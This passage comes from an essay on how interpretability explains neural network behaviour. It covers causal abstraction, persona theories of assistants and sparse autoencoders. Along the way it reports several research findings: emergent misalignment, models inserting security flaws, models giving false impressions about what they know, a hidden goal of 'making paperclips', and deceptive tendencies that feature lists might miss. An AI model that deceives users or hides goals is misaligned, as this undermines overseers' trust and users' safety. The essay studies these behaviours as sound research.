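They also tried this on GPT-2 models trained to work out whether logical expressions are true, a task with only 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, single accounts covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. But the researchers assigned inputs to accounts based on which swaps had succeeded, so the combinations describe which account fits which input but don't explain why the network would treat those inputs differently.

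### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
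- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would make the network produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, though they acknowledge exceptions to the second and third.

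A roundabout algorithm for adding three numbers shows how such a map can work. It multiplies the first two numbers, adds all three numbers to the product, and then subtracts the first number times the second. The result is always the correct sum. For 4, 5 and 6, it is 20 + 15 − 20 = 15. If we replace the product from the first step with the one from a run on 3, 8 and 1, the algorithm predicts 24 + 15 − 20 = 19.

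An ordinary adding network would not normally output 19, but an unrestricted map can make it do so. The input can be recovered from each state, so the map can identify both runs, compute the 19 that the algorithm requires, and put the layer into a state from which the later layers will output 19. The swap succeeds because the map does the multiplication, even though the network has never multiplied anything.

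The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps by training. In the first task, a network had to classify whether two pairs of objects either both matched or both failed to match. The researchers compared three kinds of map: one that used neurons as they are, one that allowed rotations and similar linear changes, and one that was itself a small neural network. Two of the algorithms they tested fitted the third layer much less well than the first with linear maps, but fitted every layer almost perfectly with the non-linear map. So whether a layer appeared to contain an algorithm's variables depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

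The non-linear map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which could not do the task. A third algorithm, whose first step was to copy the first object, stayed at about 50% with every map, no better than guessing. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small, since the network's activations seemed to contain the information.

Sutter and colleagues' second set of experiments used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was again to complete a sentence with its indirect object, such as "Mary" when John gives her a drink. The algorithm checks whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second, then chooses the other name. With a sufficiently complex map, this algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size when their weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task, even when fully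 trained, but the algorithm still fitted the trained versions, though less well.

The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training. With an eight-layer map, the algorithm fit the model almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step. With a linear map, the fit improved roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes the linear result look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

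### Why the map is part of the explanation

If the map from a network's states to an algorithm's variables is complicated enough to do the task itself, a successful swap may be due to the map rather than the network. In the same way, a long enough key could decode any page of random letters as a soup recipe, but the recipe would be in the key. Researchers who claim that a network follows an algorithm therefore need to say how they read the algorithm's variables from the network's states. Their claim is much weaker if the reading takes an eight-layer network than if it takes only a rotation.

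Researchers disagree about how strict the limit should be. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build linearity into the theory, because some networks may represent things non-linearly and a strict limit would hide this. They would treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is independent reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who used probes had a similar, unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be.

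One useful check is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with other names, it failed. A map that has memorised particular names can't support the claim that the network compares names in general. However, the maps in their main experiments did work on new prompts that used names from the training set, so success on new inputs is convincing only if those inputs differ from the training prompts in ways that matter to the account.

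### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even without elaborate maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

They first looked for circuits, which here are subsets of the network's neurons and connections that give the right answer on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then asked which logical operations, such as AND and OR, the neurons in these circuits could be carrying out, and found 25 interpretations that exactly matched the neurons' activations.

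Méloux and colleagues next started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true. The researchers tested only these two algorithms, and both passed every interchange intervention. Between them, the algorithms could be placed in the network in 159 ways, each with 100% accuracy.

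Several working circuits can be compatible, since a network may have redundant parts and each circuit could be a real way for it to reach the answer. The two algorithms conflict more clearly because they describe different steps between the same inputs and the same output. If both pass the usual tests, those tests don't establish which steps the network takes.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, even if it isn't unique. They also suggest that we could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. They note that philosophers of science often accept multiple explanations of one phenomenon, but usually because those explanations answer different questions or simplify in different ways. In this experiment, both the question and the permitted simplifications were fixed.

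### Charging for complexity

One response from 2026 is to choose among explanations by how much it takes to state and understand them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* calls this approach compositional interpretability. An explanation must divide the network into components and describe each well enough for a reader to reconstruct what it does, at least approximately. "This component is a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this requirement. Among the explanations that meet it, we should prefer the one with the shortest total description:

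total cost = cost of the wiring + cost of describing each component + cost of interpreting the components

The first two drawbacks depend on how we divide up the network, and the third depends on how much the components differ from concepts people already have.

Suppose we describe part of a network as a single block using 100 bits and need another 20 to interpret it, for a total of 120. We then divide the block into several simpler components. Describing the components takes 40 bits, the wiring takes 20 and the interpretation takes 45. The new total is 105, so the division improves the explanation. If the components were strange non-linear functions that took 80 bits to interpret, the total would be 140 and we would do better to keep the block. In general, a division is worthwhile if it removes at least as many bits from the description as it adds to the interpretation.

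Unlike interchange interventions, this gives the basicness requirement a penalty for explaining a behaviour by components that are just as complicated. Cummins's measures of a good analysis have a similar purpose, but on those measures complex organisation is a sign that the analysis has accomplished something. In compositional interpretability, complex organisation counts against an explanation, and we should accept it only when it makes the components simple enough.

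Causal abstraction requires researchers to start with an algorithm to test, and if the map is unrestricted, they can make almost any algorithm fit. In compositional interpretability, researchers start with the network and look for simple ways to divide it, which may then suggest algorithms. Non-linear components are allowed but may be harder to interpret.

The least secure part of the proposal is its measure of how much explanation a reader needs, because this varies from reader to reader. A mathematician might need only a few words to understand a Fourier transform, while someone else might need a textbook. In practice, researchers can more easily minimise the length of the descriptions of the wiring and the components, hoping that whatever is short to describe will also be easy to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* relates this hope to a conjecture that people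 can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, without assuming that the conjecture is true.

### From an experiment to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues offer another response, a logic of inference for interpretability. It consists of principles for deciding what researchers can conclude from a given result, rather than a formula for ranking explanations.

They start from the premise that every conclusion depends on how researchers made the measurement, and they recommend treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers can work out what task an animal is doing even from neurons that don't individually respond to the task. Someone who looked only for neurons that do would miss the information spread across the others.

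The next principles separate conclusions that are easily confused. A network may contain information without using it. A component may affect the behaviour without doing what researchers think it does. Knowing what each component does may not be enough to know how the components depend on one another.

An experiment on mice illustrates the last of these. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a region in each half of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Silencing one side alone would not have shown where the recovery came from, but together the results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other.

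Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsidering the original choice of components. They cite research in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly stable during training and across model sizes, although different components carried it out. For Méloux and colleagues' network, this would mean asking what the 85 circuits have in common before choosing one. The answer might be a more abstract account than any single circuit provides.

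These principles would discourage researchers from treating a successful swap as a complete explanation. They do not guarantee that only one account will remain, and Hu and colleagues do not set a standard for how simple a component's role must be.

### The account that always passes

On one of the seven accounts of GPT-2's addition, the layer being tested holds the sum of all three numbers and GPT-2 simply outputs it. This account passed perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, where the three numbers were still separate.

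This happened because the test transfers everything that determines the answer. If the 256 dimensions carry all three numbers from the run on 1, 2, 3, then swapping them into the run on 4, 5, 6 makes GPT-2 answer 6, whether or not it has added anything yet. The account's explanation is then that GPT-2 answered 6 because it was in a state that leads to 6. A malicious answer could be explained in the same way, by saying that the model was in one of the states that lead to malicious answers.

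Pîslar and colleagues call this account the "trivial model" and accept that it leaves GPT-2 a black box. When they measure the strength of a combination of accounts, they don't count the inputs it leaves to the trivial model. But because the trivial model's score on the swaps was perfect, they had to recognise it as trivial from its content. Geiger and colleagues likewise observe that any behaviour can be written as a causal model with two variables, an input and an output.

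An interchange intervention can therefore support part of the component reading. If the map is simple and the swaps succeed on varied inputs, the account's variables correspond to states of the network that later layers depend on. But we can tell whether those variables are simpler than the behaviour only by examining the account's steps.

Suppose someone proposes that a model first decides to lie and then lies. Researchers might find a part of the model's state that they can swap between honest and dishonest runs to make it lie exactly when this account predicts. An account that breaks lying into simpler steps might predict the results of fewer swaps correctly, yet come closer to explaining how the model lies.

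## Explanations that do not go down a level

A square peg with 2-centimetre sides won't go into a round hole 2.4 centimetres across, because the peg measures about 2.8 centimetres from corner to corner and neither it nor the board bends. A list of the positions of every particle in the wood would not help anyone see why the peg doesn't fit. Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* uses this example, from Hilary Putnam (1975), to illustrate the view that explanations in other sciences can be better than those in fundamental physics.

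The peg example clearly counts against the reduction reading, which would require the explanation to continue down to the particles. It also counts against the component reading if we take the system to be the peg alone, because the explanation then mentions none of the system's parts. It doesn't if the system is the peg and the board together, because each is then a part of the system, and their shapes explain why the peg doesn't fit.

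### The pigeon and the principle of proportionality

Sophie, a pigeon, is a harder case for the component reading. Her trainer has taught her to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. "Because the target was red" is a good explanation, although the target is not a part of Sophie. It is also better than "because the target was scarlet", although "scarlet" describes the colour more precisely. As James Woodward points out in *Proportionality* (2021), the scarlet explanation leaves out that Sophie would also have pecked at other shades of red. "Because the target was coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue one.

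Stephen Yablo, who invented the example, holds that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning they should include everything the effect needed and nothing more. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* he gives a test for this. One possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second. If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If it had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked, so coloured does not screen off red. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself, and no more general version screens it off. By the same test, the shapes of the peg and hole screen off the particles, because different particles in the same shapes would have fitted no better.

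The invented model gives a malicious answer whenever a + 2b is greater than 3. As an explanation of one such answer, "The state was (2, 1)" is too specific, because (4, 0) would have led to the same answer. "The value of a was positive" is too general, because (1, 0) leads to a harmless one. "The value of a + 2b was greater than 3" is proportional.

Yablo treats proportionality as a condition that every cause must meet. Shapiro and Sober object that this makes too many causal claims false. Suppose Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agrees and treats proportionality as a virtue that causal claims have to different degrees. On his view, "coloured" is false because it implies that Sophie would peck at any colour, whereas "scarlet" only omits something. Woodward's version seems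 better for neural networks too. The state (2, 1) did produce the malicious answer, but someone who knows only this can't predict what other states would do.

Proportionality can also favour explanations that are too general. Franklin-Hall points out that Sophie might also peck if somebody gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "She saw a red target, or one of these other things happened" is then more general than "she saw a red target", and any of these events would have been enough to make her peck. If we keep extending the list, we arrive at "something happened that makes Sophie peck", which is a dormitive explanation.

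One remedy Rubenstein discusses is to weigh generality against naturalness, roughly how much the things a description covers resemble one another. Red targets have more in common with each other than with chin-tickling. But this would not help with M, the set of states that lead to malicious answers. "The state was in M" and "a + 2b was greater than 3" cover exactly the same states, so they are equally proportional and equally natural. We still need the independence reading to prefer the formula.

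### What the particles explain

A reductionist can reply that the geometry matters only because forces between the atoms keep the wooden peg rigid, so the lower level explains why the higher-level account works. According to Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, most philosophers of explanation now accept that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. Many reductionists still hold that higher-level phenomena are reducible in principle.

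The reply is correct, but it answers a different question. Someone who knows that the peg is square and rigid can explain why it doesn't fit without knowing why it is rigid. The lower level is more useful for predicting when the higher-level account will fail. A wax peg might go into the hole on a hot day, and a chemist could work out how hot. Similarly, a rule about a feature's strength might hold only while later layers respond to the feature in the usual way, and researchers who know how those layers work can predict when the rule will fail.

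Neural networks also weaken one argument for preferring higher-level explanations. In his later work, Woodward holds that proportionality allows general descriptions but doesn't require them. Rubenstein notes that a complete physical description would then satisfy proportionality best. Woodward answers that nobody has such a description, because nobody knows the exact physical state of a pigeon or a peg. But researchers can record every activation in a network, so they need other reasons to prefer a formula like a + 2b > 3. For example, the formula shows which differences in the state matter, and people can understand it.

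### Four questions about one behaviour

Robertson and Wilson describe a child who asks why something happened, understands the answer, and asks again because she wants an explanation at a different level. In their other example, a bushfire, the explanation that lightning started the fire competes with the explanation that a discarded match did, since it is very unlikely that both did. The lightning explanation does not compete with one that cites the effect of climate change on extreme weather.

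The explanations of a model's behaviour often don't compete either, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Sophie pecks at a target | GPT-4o suggests robbing a bank |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system do it? | Cells in her eyes respond to red light, and her brain turns their signals into a movement | Features for villainous speech become active, and later layers turn them into words |
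| What set it off? | A red target appeared | A user asked how to get money quickly |
| What in its design or training led to it? | Her trainer rewarded her for pecking at red things | Engineers trained it on wrong advice about car maintenance |
| Why this and not that? | She chose the left target because only that one was red | It answered differently from the original GPT-4o because only it had received the bad training |

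The component reading fits only the first question. An answer to the second can cite an input, and an answer to the third can cite something that happened long before the prompt. An answer to the fourth must cite a difference, which need not be a component and depends on what we compare. The difference is a component if we compare the model before and after ablating a feature, but it may be in the prompts if we compare one model's answers to two prompts.

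The independence reading is useful for all four. "She has a mechanism for pecking" is a poor answer to the first question, and "something set off her pecking" is a poor answer to the second for the same reason.

Some good explanations refer to facts outside the system rather than to its components. In an example of Yablo's, someone wins a prize on a game show because her beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. Listing the beliefs would be too specific, since she would also have won if the questions had been different. A language model might likewise pass an exam because most of what it learned about the subject is true. Examining its components could reveal what it learned, but not whether that was true.

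### The persona selection model

We can also explain what a language model does by describing the character it has adopted, without mentioning any of the model's parts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of AI assistants. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people and fictional characters, and so learns to simulate many personas. In post-training, developers train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant. According to the theory, this stage refines one persona, the Assistant, and we can predict much of what the AI will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

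On this theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is helpful and a 2% probability that it is malicious. A helpful assistant would slip a security flaw into a user's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one would do so 50% of the time. If engineers train the model on an example in which the Assistant does this, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that it is malicious:

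(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0100 / 0.0198 ≈ 51%

Malicious answers to questions unrelated to code also become more likely, as in emergent misalignment. Now suppose the user in the training example had asked for insecure code, and that either kind of assistant would have supplied it 90% of the time. The example is then no evidence of malice, so the probability that the assistant is malicious stays at 2%. As this predicts, models did not become broadly misaligned when researchers trained them on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it.

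The numbers are invented, and real training need not follow Bayes' rule so neatly. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training does nothing except update probabilities in this way.

*The Persona Selection Model* cites several other experiments in support of the theory. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Another model was trained on written statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training had included no examples of this. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This is a common goal of dangerous AIs in stories, and the model's post-training is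 very unlikely to have encouraged it.

Models' internal activations also provide evidence. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three open models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded the average activations for each role. The activations differed most between roles that resembled the usual assistant and roles that did not. They also ran the same texts through the pretrained-only version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly identical directions of variation. The assistant therefore seems to occupy a place in a range of characters that existed before post-training.

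Marks and colleagues warn that this sort of evidence may favour their theory unfairly, since patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns that post-training creates. They also have to account for mistakes that people rarely make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They suggest that the network is simulating a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it well, like a novelist who doesn't know the science a character is supposed to know. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and strange behaviour can always be explained as a poor simulation.

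The theory also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message instead of writing the Assistant's reply. The message said that a coin toss would decide between a task the Assistant likes (a probability puzzle) and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water). The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text that was not its own, or the network itself may have acquired preferences.

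An example from Marks and colleagues shows what we could miss by looking only at personas. Suppose engineers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so neither character is lying, but the user still gets a false impression of what the model knows. The user would see the same denial in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask how the model produces the denial, which calls for an explanation in terms of components.

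### Is a persona a summary or a cause?

"The model talks like a villain because it has adopted a villain's persona" could just summarise how the model talks. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?*, define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A persona in this sense is a summary, though a useful one if it lets us predict behaviour we have not seen. But they also argue that particular structures inside the model produce these dispositions, and they divide this claim into three hypotheses.

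Their first hypothesis is that persona vectors act as gateways, each giving access to many responses that the weights already make possible. Steering with these vectors works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. We would expect this if the vectors select what later layers do instead of editing a finished answer.

The second is that a small number of directions can describe the differences between personas. Lu and colleagues found that four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study.

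The third hypothesis is that models tend to settle into certain regions of this space and stay there. There is partial evidence for three regions: the helpful assistant, an evil persona, and "Aura", a persona that claims to be conscious. Many other characters may have no region of their own. A model can play Charles Darwin, for instance, but research that Beckmann and Butlin cite suggests that playing historical figures leaves its internal representations of what is true largely unchanged, while emergent misalignment changes them more.

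Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether a persona's internal state affects what the model writes next. A transformer stores information about each token, which its attention heads use when it produces later ones. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as Aura. They left the words unchanged but shifted the stored information towards the assistant by about 15%, only in some layers and only for the model's own earlier words. They then asked the model ten times who it was. Every answer described the model as a "ghost in the machine" without the change and as a "language model" with it. On 12 other questions, the change lowered the model's average score for resembling Aura from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

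The change would have made no difference if only the words of the conversation had mattered, so the stored state is a cause of the later answers, at least in this model and conversation. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they have not shown how later layers turn the state into words.

The answer depends on what "persona" means. If it means the set of dispositions, "the model called itself a ghost because it had the Aura persona" explains one answer by a general tendency, as when we explain a broken glass by its fragility. If it means the stored state, the explanation refers to something inside the model that acts between prompt and answer, and only this kind of explanation could satisfy the component reading.

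Beckmann and Butlin mainly ask which things associated with a language model might be minds, and they consider the objection that personas are more like personalities. The objection matters less for explanation, since Anna's shyness can help explain why she said nothing at a party without being a second person inside her.

### The charge of reductionism

If characters and training can explain so much, researchers might do better to spend less time looking for circuits. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for something like this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They consider the field misguidedly reductionist, and their argument has five main premises:

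1. Complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another in weak and nonlinear ways, don't easily reduce to simple mechanisms. Scientists study them at higher levels, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without following every molecule.
2. Large AI models are complex systems.
3. People need explanations short enough to grasp, but the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, a much smaller model would probably have been enough.
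4. Shortening an explanation means leaving out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.
5. More than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting value.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should work from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to steer the model.

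The first two premises count against the reduction reading but not the component reading. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules, but they explain storms in terms of fronts and air masses, which are parts of the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation of components matters more than any component alone, and philosophers of mechanism would agree.

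The third premise is stronger if the aim is to explain everything a model does, because an explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter. The account of how a small network adds on a circle takes about a page, and Gong and colleagues' account of tool calls, though incomplete, deals with a model with eight billion parameters. But some behaviours may depend on so many components that no short explanation would be accurate.

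The fourth premise also applies to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty is a simpler description than most circuits, so it is at least as likely to miss unusual cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the fifth premise with a list of disappointing results. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but in 2020 researchers replaced layers of the network with random values and found that some of the maps barely changed. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

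These were serious failures, but the record has improved since the article appeared in May 2025. Wang and colleagues, for example, could use their toxic persona feature to detect misalignment before the usual tests did. In any case, the poor results of certain methods don't show that researchers were wrong to look for parts.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge that people who look for mechanisms must be reductionists. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that lower levels are no more important or real than higher ones. Which level matters most depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or understanding how it generalises.

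Williams and colleagues also criticise some interpretability researchers for writing as if each network had one true set of features. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits a feature into several narrower ones, researchers often take this as a sign that they have not yet found the right set. Williams and colleagues suggest there may be no single right set, and that different sets may be useful for different purposes.

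This reply shows that "we should not look for mechanisms" does not follow from "AI models are complex systems". It does not answer the premises about length, unusual cases and past results, because a higher-level mechanism may also be hard to find or too complicated to follow.

Both sides reject the reduction reading, and neither objects to the independence reading. Williams and colleagues defend the component reading, as long as the parts can be at any level. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that explanations by parts will be useful for large models, and think researchers can make models safer without them. But the patterns the two recommend studying are inside the model, and some philosophers would count them as parts.

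## How much reduction interpretability needs

Researchers who explain a model's behaviour by its components need a reason to stop at those components rather than continue to lower-level ones. If a feature explains a malicious answer, the neurons that make up the feature might explain it better, and the weights better still. Almost nobody accepts that the weights give the best explanation, but the flaw in the argument is hard to identify.

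### The stop problem

Franklin-Hall raises this difficulty for philosophers of mechanism. They think we explain a heartbeat better by describing the heart's parts than by treating the heart as a black box, but they also think we can usually leave out its atoms. But if describing the heart's parts improves the explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it again. Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem. To solve it, mechanists must show what we gain by stopping early, or at least that we lose nothing.

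Mechanists often answer that there is something different to explain at each level. The heart's valves help explain the heartbeat, and the cells in a valve help explain the valve. A reductionist can reply that scientists divide the work this way only because nobody could understand the whole explanation at once.

Franklin-Hall leaves the stop problem open because she thinks mechanists must first say what counts as one level down. Her example is a neuron that releases chemicals at one end when different chemicals reach the other. The textbook explanation is that channels open in the cell's membrane, sodium rushes in, and an electrical change travels along the cell.

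Suppose we divide the neuron into four chunks of equal length. The incoming chemicals change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases chemicals of its own. This account is true but explains very little. The chunks even pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability, since interfering with a chunk can change what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes every chunk.

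We could do the same to a 32-layer transformer by dividing it into four blocks of eight layers. The prompt changes the state of the first block, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth produces a malicious answer. Each block is part of the model and operates between prompt and answer. Mutual manipulability does not exclude this explanation, so the component reading needs another way to exclude it.

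### Two replies

One reply is that an explanation can stop at whatever parts a field takes for granted. Franklin-Hall quotes a suggestion of this kind from Machamer, Darden and Craver, who in 2000 described components as parts that a scientist, research group or field accepts as relatively fundamental. She objects that this only reports what scientists do, and compares it to defining a species as any group that taxonomists recognise as a species.

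The reply is even less helpful for neural networks, because interpretability researchers don't agree on which parts to treat as basic. Many began with neurons and attention heads, then moved to the latents of sparse autoencoders, and some now prefer pieces of the weights. They can't choose among these by asking at what level their field stops explaining.

Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, offer a better reply. They argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out, because it usually has to cover many cases. Some omissions leave exactly the components, powers and organisation that produce the phenomenon in general. For example, a bicycle's gear ratio depends on how many teeth its cogs have. Adding that the cogs are steel describes one bicycle more fully but doesn't better explain how gears work, since aluminium cogs with the same number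 of teeth would give the same ratio.

This shows that more detail does not always make an explanation better, but it doesn't settle which level to choose. A reductionist could accept that we should leave out irrelevant details and still want the relevant ones described in terms of atoms. The reply does suggest a test, whether a further detail makes any difference to the phenomenon we want to explain. The answer depends on the phenomenon. The metal affects how quickly the cogs wear out but not the gear ratio.

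### Are latents a natural place to stop?

If we ignore the hardware, a neural network can't be broken down further than its individual weights, but it doesn't follow that an explanation should go that far. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal a natural set of units at a higher level than weights, somewhat as chemists can explain reactions in terms of elements without mentioning quarks.

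In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

One reason for doubt was feature splitting, in which a latent from a small autoencoder becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger autoencoder had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. The three may seem more basic than the single latent.

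However, an autoencoder can also learn narrower latents because training rewards it for using few latents at a time. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and would use only one. Training therefore favours the nine, even though the network has only six features, and the larger autoencoder's latents would match the network's own units less closely.

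Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They then added latents from one autoencoder to another, a method they call stitching. Some latents from the 1,536-latent autoencoder improved the 768-latent one's reconstruction because they captured information it had missed. For instance, the larger autoencoder had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already contained. Some of these resembled several of its latents, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

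They then trained a second autoencoder to rewrite the directions of 49,152 latents as combinations of 2,304 new units, with about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Many of the new units closely resembled latents that a small autoencoder found directly. Given descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini identified the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

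So the Einstein latent is not atomic, but "scientist" may not be at a lower level than "Einstein". Both are directions in the same layer, and the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 uses one to compute the other. The breakdown is also incomplete, since the new units accounted for only 55% of the variation among the latents' directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results weaken one reason for stopping at latents, that latents are the network's natural parts, but researchers can still stop there for convenience.

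### The strong feature hypothesis

Some hopes for sparse autoencoders depend on the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that everything a network computes can be described in terms of features, each with its own direction and a simple meaning that people can understand. If it were true, researchers could in principle list every feature of a model and check that none is dangerous. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many properties as directions, but the strong hypothesis faces several objections.

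It isn't clear which meanings are simple. "Dog" can be divided into greyhounds, poodles and other breeds, and "greyhound" can be divided further into racing dogs and pets. A longer list of features can make finer distinctions without helping anyone understand the network. For example, an autoencoder with enough latents could assign one to every passage in its training data, but this would only produce an index of the passages.

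A network may also use values that have no simple meaning outside its own calculation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to count the repetitions, but the count need not correspond to anything in the input or output. If a latent is such a counter, researchers who interpret it by reading the texts that activate it might never discover what it does.

A network also doesn't have to represent every pattern in its behaviour, as the example of the chess program and its discovered attacks showed. If a model's tendency to deceive were one of the patterns it doesn't represent, a complete list of the model's features could leave that tendency out.

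Even when a feature exists, naming it may still leave the model's behaviour unexplained, because a list of features and their meanings doesn't include what produces each feature or what uses it.

Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite these objections, because a researcher looking for one worrying feature needs only that feature to be among those the autoencoder finds. But if the researcher finds nothing worrying among those features, they can't infer that the model is safe unless everything worrying would have appeared there.

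### Taking the weights apart

Some researchers have started to decompose a network's weights, which help carry out its computation, instead of its activations, which are results of that computation. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) applied this idea mainly to small artificial models whose mechanisms they already knew. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

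The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The pieces are trained to be simple and to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Researchers should also be able to ablate the others in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output much.

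The last condition is meant to prevent splitting one mechanism into several. Suppose a network multiplies a number by 2, whatever the text is about. A misleading decomposition might have a piece for dogs and a piece for cats that each multiply by 2, and a leftover piece that multiplies by −2. They add up to the right weight, 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and the dog piece alone gives the right answer for text about dogs. But if we remove only the leftover piece, the dog and cat pieces together multiply by 4. The decomposition fails the test because the network has no separate mechanisms for dogs and cats.

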